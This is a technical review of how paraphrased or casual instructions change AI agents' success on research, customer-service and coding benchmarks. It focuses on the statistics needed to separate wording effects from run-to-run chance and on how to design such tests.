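Differences between tasks and between repeated runs can account for much of the variance in agents' results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), differences between the 642 tasks explained 32% of the variance in outcomes, the choice of model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The remaining 65% combined run-to-run variation with effects of particular combinations, such as one model's trouble with one task. Mustahsan and colleagues isolated the variation between runs by asking search agents each GAIA question 64 times. Differences between questions accounted for 30% to 77% of the variance, depending on the model and the difficulty level, and differences between repeated runs of the same question accounted for the rest.

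These shares are easy to misread when success is rare. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o had the lowest share of variance between questions, 30%, which Mustahsan and colleagues call poor reliability, but it answered only 6.6% of the questions correctly. Two runs of a task with success probability *p* disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the run-to-run variance, so GPT-4o's outcome would flip between two identical runs on about 9% of questions. GPT-5 had a better share, 63%, and succeeded 44.2% of the time, yet its outcome would flip on about 18% of questions. GPT-4o's outcomes would flip less often mainly because it nearly always failed.

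None of these agent studies varied the phrasing. The clearest comparison of repeated calls with paraphrased ones comes from a study of models that judge a robot's progress from images. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) sent 300 pairs of a robot recording and an instruction to each model ten times. The standard deviation of the ratings was 0.09 across identical calls and 0.52 across paraphrases, so chance explains very little of the instability. Those models give one rating per call, whereas an agent takes many steps, so chance can affect its results more.

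### What chance alone can produce

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent attempts 26 tasks, as in the Princeton customer-service tests, with five runs per task in the original wording and five in paraphrases. The agent succeeds 70% of the time in both, so wording has no effect.

Treat the 130 runs in each condition as independent. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

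√(0.7 × 0.3 / 130) ≈ 0.040,

or about 4 percentage points. Both conditions have this error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 5.7 points. A 95% interval for the drop extends about 11 points either side of the estimate. The five-point drop from 75% to 70% would be an unremarkable result here.

The capped ratio should be 1, but it averages about 0.97. In roughly half of such experiments, the paraphrases do at least as well as the original wording by luck, and the cap sets the ratio to 1. In the other half, the ratio averages about 0.94, and there are no ratios above 1 to offset the low ones. About one experiment in ten gives a ratio below 0.9.

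The bias is larger for weak agents. When an agent succeeds 22% of the time with both wordings, the capped ratio averages about 0.92, because the same few unlucky runs remove a larger fraction of its successes. A strong agent can therefore appear more robust than a weak one even when neither is sensitive to wording. The uncapped ratio and the percentage-point drop don't have this problem, since lucky and unlucky results nearly cancel.

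The best-to-worst range is biased upwards too, and the bias grows with the number of phrasings. If every phrasing has a true success rate of 70% and gets its own 130 independent runs, the expected range is as follows.

| Phrasings tried | Expected range from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 9.3 points |
| 10 | 12.4 points |
| 20 | 15.0 points |

A worst-case drop has a similar bias. With five phrasings, the lowest-scoring one falls nearly 5 points below the true rate on average, purely by chance. In the ten passes by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores differed by up to 6 points on a benchmark with 500 tasks. If they had labeled the passes as ten phrasings, they could have reported that range as an effect of wording.

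### When runs are not independent

If an airline task is easy, all five runs of it will probably succeed, so they give less evidence about airline tasks in general than runs of five different tasks would. Suppose 70% of the outcome variance in the illustration lies between tasks, which is within the range Mustahsan and colleagues measured. The standard error of the drop then depends on what the tester compares.

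| Comparison | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| The same 26 tasks in both wordings | 3.1 points |
| All runs treated as independent | 5.7 points |
| 26 tasks in one wording, 26 others in the other | 11.1 points |

When both sides of the comparison use the same tasks, differences in task difficulty cancel out, and the capped ratio averages about 0.98 instead of 0.97. If the tasks differ, one set may be easier. The usual calculation, which pools all runs, gives an answer between the correct values for these two cases, so it is wrong for both.

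Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same pattern in real data from models that wrote programs in a single turn for 99 problems. Intervals from pooled runs were about half the correct width for a claim about new problems, and about twice the correct width for a claim about those 99. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The pooled standard error was 2.5 points, while the standard error for a claim about the wider population of tasks was 7.3 points. Extra runs kept shrinking the pooled figure, even though 20 tasks provide limited information about other tasks.

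The formula for confidence intervals in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper pools all the runs, but a later formula correctly keeps tasks and runs separate.

In Gupta's study, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, a difference of 14 failures with 160 runs behind each percentage. But those 160 runs cover only 20 tasks, each attempted twice per setting, under two scaffolds, with and without deliberate tool faults. If most of the 14 additional failures came from two or three tasks, another set of 20 might show a much smaller drop.

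### A design that can isolate wording

A tester should start by running the same tasks in both conditions, with the same tools, starting data and grader. Comparing each task's results across the two conditions then cuts the standard error in the illustration from 11.1 points to 3.1.

The tester also needs to repeat the original wording to see how often outcomes change when the instruction doesn't. The tester can then compare the flips between original and paraphrase with the flips between two runs of the original. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade text, uses agreement between repeats of the same prompt as a ceiling on how much agreement paraphrases could achieve. It also points out that a low ceiling hides sensitivity to wording. In an extreme case, counting flips can miss the effect entirely. If an agent succeeds on a task half the time with the original wording, comparing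 those runs with any others will show a flip half the time, even if the paraphrase makes the agent fail every time. The drop in success rate would reveal that effect clearly.

Some formal tests also need the control. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes one test for outputs and another for the sequence of actions. The output test checks whether results are perfectly consistent across the original and its variants. Given enough tasks, an agent with ordinary run-to-run variation will fail that test whether or not it is sensitive to wording. The action test is better suited to detecting sensitivity to wording because it compares the similarity among original runs, among variant runs, and between the two groups. If wording has no effect, a variant run should resemble an original run as closely as two original runs resemble each other. The calculation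 needs at least two runs of the original per task, although the paper describes its experiments as using one.

Zhang and Guo handle chance differently, by subtracting the flip rate for one type of rewording from the rate for another. Run-to-run variation raises both rates, so subtracting removes much of it. The individual flip rates still include it.

Testers should try several phrasings of each task, because repeating a single phrasing only measures that phrasing more precisely. They should also run each phrasing several times, because a single failure could be due to chance rather than the wording. With a fixed budget, testing more phrasings leaves fewer runs for each.

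The tester should calculate the interval around the drop by resampling tasks. This means drawing 26 tasks at random from the 26, allowing repeats, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a task is drawn, the tester includes all its runs in both wordings. The tester computes the drop, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *How GUI Agents Fail* did this 10,000 times with 169 tasks. Unlike pooling runs, this method accounts for the fact that a paraphrase may be harmless on one task and very harmful on another. It can't make up for a small or unusual set of tasks, and with only 26 the interval is rough.

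Results pooled across several models need similar care, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. *JudgeSense* found that treating sibling versions of a model as independent overstated precision by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. Zhang and Guo resample models first, then benchmark and scaffold combinations within each model, then questions.

If a tester has only one run per wording, McNemar's test offers a quick check. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend it for comparing two agents on the same items, and it works equally well for two wordings. It uses only the tasks that flipped, *a* from success to failure and *b* the other way:

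χ² = (|*a* − *b*| − 1)² / (*a* + *b*).

For the earlier example with 15 losses and 10 gains, χ² is 16/25 = 0.64, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. A five-point drop on 100 tasks is therefore weak evidence of a real effect when 25 tasks changed outcome.

Testers can also work out in advance how small an effect their experiment could detect. A true drop must be about 2.8 times the standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. In the illustration, that is 9 points for the paired comparison and 16 points if the runs are treated as independent. Zhou and colleagues calculate that their 99 problems, with five runs each, could not reliably show a prompt effect below about 5 points. For SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine passes through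 the benchmark per agent. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 36 passes, which is 18,000 runs of each agent at 500 tasks per pass.

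## Assistant and customer-service agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on research questions and airline customer-service tasks, using both original and reworded instructions. Gupta ran a smaller experiment with short scheduling, travel, support and shopping requests. In both studies, rewording typically lowered agents' success rates by 5 to 15 percentage points. The evidence is much stronger for the research questions than for the airline tasks or Gupta's requests.

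### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, dates from March 2024 and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026.

Each GAIA question has a short factual answer that the agent has to find or work out, perhaps by searching the web, reading an attached spreadsheet and running code. People typically answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. The grader requires an exact match with the right answer, apart from small differences in formatting.

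In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer who wants, for example, an earlier flight. The agent can look up and change records, must follow the airline's rules, and succeeds only if the database ends in the required state. The paper uses an invented example to show the kind of failure the rewording test is meant to detect. In it, an agent correctly books a flight for "Friday morning" but searches the wrong date when a colleague asks for "Friday AM".

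The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. According to the τ-bench page on the Princeton group's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling, and some requests involved dates that had already passed.

Tasks that no agent can pass shrink the percentage-point drop but don't affect the prompt robustness ratio, because agents fail them in both wordings. The results for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, fit this. In an earlier round of results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, its success rate was 49.6% on all 50 tasks and 72.3% on the 26 sound ones, but its ratio was nearly the same, at 0.86 in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* and 0.85 in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

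Each agent attempted every task several times in the original wording and then in GPT-4o's naturalistic rewrites. In further runs, the team made tools fail with 20% probability or changed the names and formats the tools used. All models used the same scaffold on a given benchmark. The team chose scaffolds that perform well but notes that others could give quite different results. It plans to test commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex.

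### Research questions

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives prompt robustness ratios for 15 agents, ranging from 0.66 to 1.00 with a median of 0.82. The median agent lost 18% of its original success rate. The median drop was about 9 percentage points, and nine agents lost at least 8 points.

The table shows five of the agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also lists the Gemini models' figures on its *Provider* page for Google and GPT-5.5's success rate on its page for that model.

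| Model | Success, original wording | Prompt robustness ratio | Approximate drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.88 | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.86 | 11 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.82 | 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.69 | 14 points |

Most of the 15 drops are too large to be chance. Run-to-run variance can be estimated from the outcome consistency the site reports for each agent. Consistency is the average of (2*p̂* − 1)², which equals 1 − 4*p̂*(1 − *p̂*), so the average variance is (1 − consistency)/4, corrected upward because there are only a few runs. On the cautious assumption that each question had three runs per wording, the standard error of the drop would be between 1.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the agent, if wording had no effect. Twelve of the 15 agents had drops more than twice their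 standard error.

For some agents, users would still notice random variation between runs more than the effect of rewording. GPT-5.5 had an outcome consistency of 0.60 on GAIA, so two runs of the same question would end differently 25% to 30% of the time. Rewording lowered its success rate by about 6 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash was much more consistent, with different outcomes on 10% to 12% of questions, but rewording lowered its success rate more.

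Flawed rewrites could explain part of the drop. If GPT-4o left out a phrase such as "in thousands", a capable agent might answer in the wrong unit and fail the exact match. But such flaws can explain only so much, because every agent received the same rewrites and one kept 96% of its 73.3% success rate. If the rewrites had made a tenth of the questions unanswerable, that agent should have lost about a tenth of its successes, unless it guessed what was missing. Another agent, which started at 68.5%, lost 23% on the same text, and most of that loss probably comes from how it handled the wording.

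GAIA agents also search the live web, which can change between batches of runs. The runs with deliberate tool failures provide a rough check on this, because they repeat the questions without the naturalistic rewrites. Fourteen of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their success rate in those runs, so rerunning the benchmark can't account for much of the drop.

The same check casts doubt on the lowest ratio in the earlier round of results. *Robustness on GAIA* reports ratios between 0.60 and 0.94 for 12 agents. The 0.60 is for o1, whose original success rate was 34.7%. But o1 also lost 23% of its success rate when tools failed and 22% when formats changed. An unusually lucky set of original runs, or something else common to all three comparisons, may have lowered all its ratios. Rewording still reduced o1's success rate more than the other changes did, but probably by less than the measured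 40%.

Rewording counts for only one ninth of the site's overall reliability score. The score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness is itself an average of the ratios for tool faults, format changes and rewording. The agent that ranks first for reliability on GAIA lost 23% of its successes to rewording, but its robustness score is still 0.91 because tool faults and format changes hardly affected it.

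### Airline customers

The airline results are less certain because they cover only 26 tasks. They also seem to come from fewer runs than the paper describes. It reports five runs of each task, or 130 in total, but GPT-5.5's published success rate of 79.5% doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 130. It does match 62 out of 78, which is three runs of each task. The other six success rates in the table below also fit 78 runs.

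The Gemini figures again come from the Google page, and the others come from *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Success, original wording | Ratio | Approximate drop | Tasks with mixed outcomes | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.84 | 13 points | 6 | 4.4 points |
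| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.92 | 6 points | 4 | 3.6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 1.00 | none | 5 | 4.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.79 | 15 points | 10 | 5.7 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.87 | 8 points | 6 | 4.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.83 | 10 points | 8 | 5.1 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 1.00 | none | 7 | 4.8 points |

The last two columns follow from the published consistency scores. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the outcomes agree and 1/9 if they don't, so the average shows how many tasks had mixed outcomes. The estimated variance is 1/3 for a mixed task and zero for the others. If *m* tasks are mixed and wording has no effect, the standard error of the drop is

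√(2 × (*m*/26) × (1/3) / 78).

The drops for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro are nearly three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline, at two standard errors. The drops for Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 could each be due to chance, although the fact that five of the seven agents did worse is some evidence of a real effect. These calculations are rough because there are only 26 tasks, and they only test whether wording mattered on those tasks. The size of the drop on other airline requests is even less certain.

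A ratio of 1.00 is weak evidence of robustness here. The ratio is capped at 1.00, so it doesn't show improvements, and GPT-5.5 could have a true drop of several points that didn't show up in 78 runs. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in only 16 of its 78 original runs, so it had few successes to lose.

The results for the five models in both tables don't clearly show that rewording does less harm in customer service, even though the agent can ask the customer what a message means. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 had higher ratios on τ-bench than on GAIA, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had slightly lower ones. Except for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose ratio was 0.69 on GAIA and 0.83 on τ-bench, the differences are small enough that 26 tasks could produce them by chance.

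The earlier round of results covered 13 agents on the same 26 tasks, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.00. The lowest was in *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, where the agent's success rate fell by about 11 points from 42.3%. *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a starting success rate of 67.7% and a ratio of 0.89 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning effort set to "xhigh".

### Broken tools and harder questions

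By the published ratios, rewording hurt most agents more than tool faults did. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents had a ratio of at least 0.95 under tool faults, but only two did under rewording. On τ-bench, six of the seven agents in the table reached 0.95 under tool faults, and two did under rewording. The seventh, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost about a fifth of its successes when tools failed, slightly more than it lost to rewording.

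Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* calls the sensitivity to rewording "a critical concern for real-world deployment". The earlier GAIA results were less one-sided because five of the 12 agents had a ratio below 0.95 when tools failed.

Tool faults and typos have no common scale of severity, so the contrast between them depends on how severe the team made each one. A tool that fails 20% of the time will often work on the next try, but a reworded request stays the same for the whole run. A tool that never recovered would presumably do far more damage. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that their tests cover only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. Still, the comparison shows that an agent can pass a demanding test of its error handling and lose a tenth or more of its successes when a user types carelessly.

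GAIA sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty, and Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relationship between difficulty and any of their robustness measures, including the one for rewording. Questions at the easiest level take one or two steps, and those at the hardest take six or more. If a phrasing created a new chance of misreading at every step, rewording should do more harm on the longer questions. With the invented 2% risk per step used earlier, and no recovery from a misreading, an agent would fail 2% to 4% of its runs at the easiest level and at least 11% at the hardest.

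This counts against the idea that small misreadings accumulate over a run. It fits better with agents misreading the request once, near the start, which would harm short and long runs about equally. Agents might also catch more of their misreadings on long questions because they read more material. The finding isn't strong enough to decide between these explanations. Splitting 165 questions into three groups makes each ratio less precise, particularly at the hardest level, where agents tend to have fewer successes to lose.

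### Short requests with several edits at once

Gupta tested 20 much simpler tasks, five for each of the four kinds of request. One example is "Book a meeting about 'Review' on 2026-01-01 at 09:00." Gupta ran two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, 160 times each at every level of editing. Half the runs included deliberate tool failures.

| Model | Original wording | Strongest edits tested | Drop |
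|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 155 of 160 (96.9%) | 141 of 160 (88.1%) | 8.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 152 of 160 (95.0%) | 142 of 160 (88.8%) | 6.3 points |

In percentage points, these drops are close to the median drop on GAIA, even though these tasks are far easier and the agents started near 100%. But the edits differ, since Gupta's strongest level adds irrelevant details and mid-task corrections to the paraphrases.

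The lighter level is more informative because it uses only synonyms, reordering and different date formats. Gupta reports that success fell most steeply between the original wording and this level, so more than half of the total drop came before the agents saw any distractions or corrections. Some of the loss therefore comes from fairly ordinary rephrasing, although the results don't separate the effect of new words from that of new date formats.

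Chance is an unlikely explanation for Gemini 2.0 Flash's drop on these 20 tasks. Its 14 extra failures amount to about three standard errors, even by the pooled calculation, which is too cautious here. It is less certain that the drop would extend to similar tasks, because that depends on how the failures were spread. If 14 tasks had one extra failure each, the standard error for a claim about similar tasks would be about 1.3 points. If two tasks had seven each, it would be about 6 points, and the 8.8-point drop would no longer be convincing evidence for that claim.

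Gupta concludes that the simpler scaffold is more robust than the one that adds self-criticism. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest edits lowered the success rate from 97.5% to 90.0% for the simpler scaffold and from 96.3% to 86.3% for the self-critical one. Each percentage is based on 80 runs, so the simpler scaffold had six extra failures and the self-critical one had eight, a difference far too small to rank them.

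Gupta's numbers don't support the paper's claim that tool faults did more harm than changed instructions, which would contradict the Princeton result. The paper reports that tool faults lowered success by 7.5 points with the simple scaffold and 10 with the other, exactly as much as editing the instruction did. In a separate test that did not vary the wording, agents facing a mixture of tool faults succeeded in 77 of 80 runs (96.3%). That is close to the 96.9% for the original wording in the main experiment, which suggests that tool faults did little harm in the separate test.

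Some of the failures Gupta describes have no obvious connection to phrasing. Travel agents failed to provide the payment information needed to confirm a booking, and support agents sometimes closed tickets that they should have passed to a higher tier. Rewording a request might make these failures more common, but they could also happen with the original wording. Scheduling was the most reliable of the four areas. Without tool faults, the simple scaffold completed every scheduling task, using about two tool calls each. In the other areas, also without tool faults, it completed between 87.5% and 91.7% of tasks, using around five calls each.

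## Coding agents given reworded requests

Coding agents seem to handle rewording better than the research and customer-service agents did. The clearest evidence comes from RealSWE, a benchmark in which Kim, Gwon and colleagues vary a request's style separately from its content.

### How a SWE-bench task works

RealSWE adapts tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In both, the agent receives a copy of a real software project, called a repository, and the text of an issue, which is a bug report or feature request posted on GitHub. The agent then searches the files, runs code and edits the project.

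The designers built these tasks from problems that programmers had already solved. They searched popular projects for accepted code changes that addressed an issue and also changed the tests, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026). They kept a task only if the tests failed without the programmer's fix and passed with it.

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* that each task has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the unrepaired project and must pass after the agent's edits. The second set already passes and must keep passing, so an agent can't repair one feature by breaking another. The agent doesn't see the first set. The tests run the code and don't use the text of the issue, so the same tests can grade the agent's edits however the issue is phrased.

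The issue texts in SWE-bench Verified are unusually complete. To build the benchmark, 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500, rejecting those with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests.

### What developers type instead

For comparison, RealSWE uses messages that *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected from open-source developers who had agreed to have their sessions with coding agents logged. Kim and colleagues took the first message of each session in an early snapshot and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or a bug fix. They then rejected more than half of these because the user hadn't written them. Most of the rejected messages were plans generated by another AI tool or text that a tool had wrapped around the request. The remaining 718 messages set RealSWE's casual style.

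| | Developers' messages | Benchmark issues |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 87% casual | 94% formal |
| Most common sentence type | Commands (51%) | Statements (89%) |
| Only the problem, or the problem and a little context | 88% | 7% |
| Bug reports that state the desired behaviour | 5% | 74% |
| Bug reports with steps to reproduce the fault | 9% | 67% |
| Feature requests that give a motivation | 9% | 96% |

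The messages differ from the issues at least as much in content as in tone.

The 718 messages may not represent developers in general. Baumann and colleagues describe their volunteers as early adopters. In the current version of the dataset, which has grown to almost 18,000 sessions, requests to create code and requests to debug each make up about 12% of all messages. Requests to explain existing code are more common, at 18%, and RealSWE doesn't cover them.

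### The drop with realistic requests

The main RealSWE test replaces each of the 381 issues with one short, casual request. About three-quarters of the requests contain only the problem, and the rest add context such as a link or a date. One reads, in full, "Add a skip-checks option to the runserver command." Each of the seven models made three runs per task in each condition, using mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold whose only tool is the command line.

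| Model | Original issues | Realistic requests | Drop, all tasks | Drop, bug fixes | Drop, feature requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 8.0 points | 10.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 6.6 points | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 8.0 points | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 5.1 points | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 7.7 points | 9.4 | 6.0 |
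| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 5.4 points | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 4.0 points | 5.2 | 2.8 |

Every model did worse with the realistic requests, by an average of 6.4 percentage points, or 13.6% in relative terms. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 points for feature requests. The agents did little extra work to make up for the shorter text, taking only 1.8% more steps on average.

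The realistic requests also moved MiMo V2.5 Pro from fourth to second in the ranking, ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. MiMo V2.5 Pro costs about 40% as much per task as Qwen3.7 Plus, so a buyer who trusted the original ranking might have paid more for a model that does no better on realistic requests.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. On the original issues, second and fourth place were only one point apart. MiMo V2.5 Pro gained 1.5 points on Qwen3.7 Plus in average success rate, with a standard error of about 1.1 points from run-to-run variation alone. Kim and colleagues report a larger shift of 3.7 points (p = 0.040) because they count a task as solved when at least two of the three runs succeed. Seven models also give 21 pairs to compare, and one comparison in twenty will pass a 5% test by chance. The other four models kept their places.

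### Taking a bug report apart

To find out what caused the drop, the team tested two DeepSeek and two MiMo models on intermediate versions of each issue. The first rewords the whole issue casually and keeps all five kinds of information. Each later version removes one more kind, until only the problem remains. The table averages the four models' published success rates on the 192 bug fixes.

| Version of the bug report | Average success | Change from the row above |
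|---|---|---|
| Original issue | 56.3% | |
| Casual wording, all information | 56.3% | 0.0 points |
| Additional information removed | 54.5% | −1.8 |
| Software environment removed as well | 55.1% | +0.7 |
| Steps to reproduce removed as well | 54.4% | −0.7 |
| Desired behaviour removed as well | 46.4% | −8.0 |

The published rates in the first two rows correspond to 1,296 successes in 2,304 runs for both the original issues and the casual versions. The totals are equal because the individual models' changes, which ranged from −1.6 to +0.9 points, happened to cancel out.

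Removing the next three kinds of information lowered success by less than two points in total, and none of those steps lowered any model's success significantly. Removing the desired behaviour then lowered success significantly for all four models, by between 7 and 9 points each. About four-fifths of the 9.9-point drop from the original issue to the bare problem came from that last step, and none came from the step that changed only the style.

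Removing the desired behaviour last could have exaggerated its effect, since it may matter more once everything else is gone. The team checked this on the two DeepSeek models by removing the desired behaviour from five starting versions, including one with all the information present. Success fell in all ten comparisons, by 6.4 to 10.4 points, and seven of the drops were significant.

The split is less clear for the 189 feature requests. Casual rewording lowered average success by 1.8 points, removing additional information raised it by 0.7, and removing the motivation lowered it by 3.4. Removing the motivation still accounts for most of the net loss of 4.5 points, but the loss from rewording was more than half as large. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash did significantly worse without the motivation, dropping 7.1 points.

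### How small an effect the test could miss

The team compared the original and casual wording for four models on two kinds of task. None of the eight differences was significant after it corrected for multiple tests, but each model's results are too imprecise to rule out an effect. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 1.1 on bug fixes, and from a loss of 8.8 to a gain of 3.6 on feature requests.

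Averaging the four models gives a more precise estimate. Based on the variation among each model's three passes, the standard error of the average change is about 0.6 points on bug fixes and 0.7 on feature requests. The casual versions therefore probably changed average success on these particular bug fixes by no more than about a point in either direction. The 1.8-point loss on feature requests is over 2.5 times its standard error, more than run-to-run variation would normally produce, so it may be a small real effect even though no single model showed it convincingly.

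Those standard errors apply only to these tasks and these rewrites. Each issue had one casual version, and all four models received the same one. If GPT-5.4 produced a few awkward rewrites of the feature requests, they would have lowered all four scores together. The layout also changed somewhat, because the team removed form headings and sorted the sentences by the kind of information they contained. This makes the bug-fix result more impressive, since the agents coped with a new tone and a new layout at once.

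Even the lowest interval for bug fixes extends only to a loss of 5.2 points, compared with a median loss of about 9 points on the research questions in the Princeton study. But the Princeton rewrites contained typos, fragments and abbreviations, while RealSWE's are tidy sentences that leave all code, error messages and file paths unchanged. An agent can search the project for an exact error message whether the surrounding sentence is formal or casual. RealSWE doesn't test mistakes such as a misremembered function name, which would leave the agent without the correct name to search for.

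Coding tasks may also leave less room for wording to matter. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed 45,769 tasks that one open model had attempted about five times each. The model solved half of the tasks on every attempt and never solved another third. The best predictors of success were how scattered the required edits were and how large the project was. The issue's language was noticeably related to success mainly on tasks of medium difficulty. Each task had only one wording, so the study can't show what rewording would do, but its results fit the small effects in RealSWE.

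### Why the desired behaviour matters

Suppose a developer reports that a program crashes when it exports an empty table. One agent makes the program write an empty file, and another makes it display a clear error message. Both fixes stop the crash, but if the original programmer chose the empty file, the second will fail the hidden tests. Adding "it should write an empty file" to the report makes the expected fix clear, but adding details of the operating system doesn't help.

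The second agent has understood the request perfectly well, so its failure shouldn't count as sensitivity to wording.

*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) summarises surveys in which human developers rank steps to reproduce a fault among the most useful parts of a report. But these steps made no measurable difference to the four models in RealSWE, possibly because an agent can often write its own test of the fault once it has a description of what goes wrong.

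Another experiment seems to contradict RealSWE on how much it matters to state the desired behaviour. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite SWE-bench Verified issues, leaving out one to three kinds of information. One open model's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%, a much larger drop than any in RealSWE. Failure was most strongly associated with leaving out error information and less strongly with leaving out the desired behaviour, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

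The two results are compatible because RealSWE always keeps the problem statement, which describes what is going wrong, while Vijayvargiya and colleagues sometimes removed that information. An agent that doesn't know what has failed has to find the bug before it can consider what the program should do instead.

RealSWE's 6.4-point drop may also overstate what developers lose by writing briefly. All its tasks come from issues whose writers thought the extra details worth including. Developers may write one line mainly when one line is enough, as with a misspelled label or an obvious crash. Removing details from a complicated issue produces a request of realistic length, but a developer might have described that task more fully.

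### User-style rewrites that change everything at once

Garg, Steenhoek and Huang built an earlier test of the same kind in *Saving SWE-Bench* (2026). They studied how developers talk to coding agents and used the patterns they found to rewrite existing benchmark issues as user-style requests. The repository and the task stay the same, so a lower score can't come from harder bugs. But as Kim and colleagues point out, the rewriting changes several properties of the text at once.

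That design measures how far a leaderboard score overstates success on requests that resemble real ones. Because it and RealSWE's seven-model comparison both change style and content together, neither can show how much of the difference comes from wording.

A user-style benchmark could separate the effect of casual wording from the effect of missing information by adding a casual version of each task that keeps all the information. This would require one more set of runs.

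### Conversations and stronger agents

RealSWE did not test the strongest models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Its only model from either company was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not among the four models in the test of style. Kim and colleagues list GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 among the systems they left out. They also used only one scaffold, so a commercial coding agent with its own planning and checking routines might respond differently to the same text.

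The agents also couldn't ask questions. Baumann and colleagues found that agents in real sessions rarely ask for clarification, but users object to or correct the agent's work in 45.7% of turns. A missing detail may therefore lead to an extra message from the user instead of a failed task. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incompletely specified tasks, suggests how much clarification could help. Agents succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often when their goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. The study estimates that if their questions were answered, they would succeed 5 points more often with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one.

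However, agents can do worse when they have to learn the requirements through conversation. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 75 tasks in which a simulated developer starts with a vague request and reveals the requirements over several messages. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 50.7% with the full description to 26.7%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. The developer's terse manner accounted for little of this drop, since both models still reached only 29.3% with a neutral simulated user who explained the requirements when asked.

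In 287 failed runs, technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each accounted for about a third of the problems identified, while misunderstandings (misinterpretations and bad assumptions) accounted for about 14%.

*UserSWE* (2026) covers still newer models. Some of its tasks open with a precise description of the symptom and others with only a vague impression of it. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.656 on the precise tasks and 0.388 on the vague ones, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.671 and 0.540. The two groups contain different tasks, so the vague ones may simply be harder. But all the agents attempted the same tasks, so difficulty can't explain why the gap ranged from 0.268 for Fable 5.1 to −0.088 for DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, which scored higher on the vague tasks. Vague descriptions also give agents less information, so these differences may reflect how well agents fill in missing facts.

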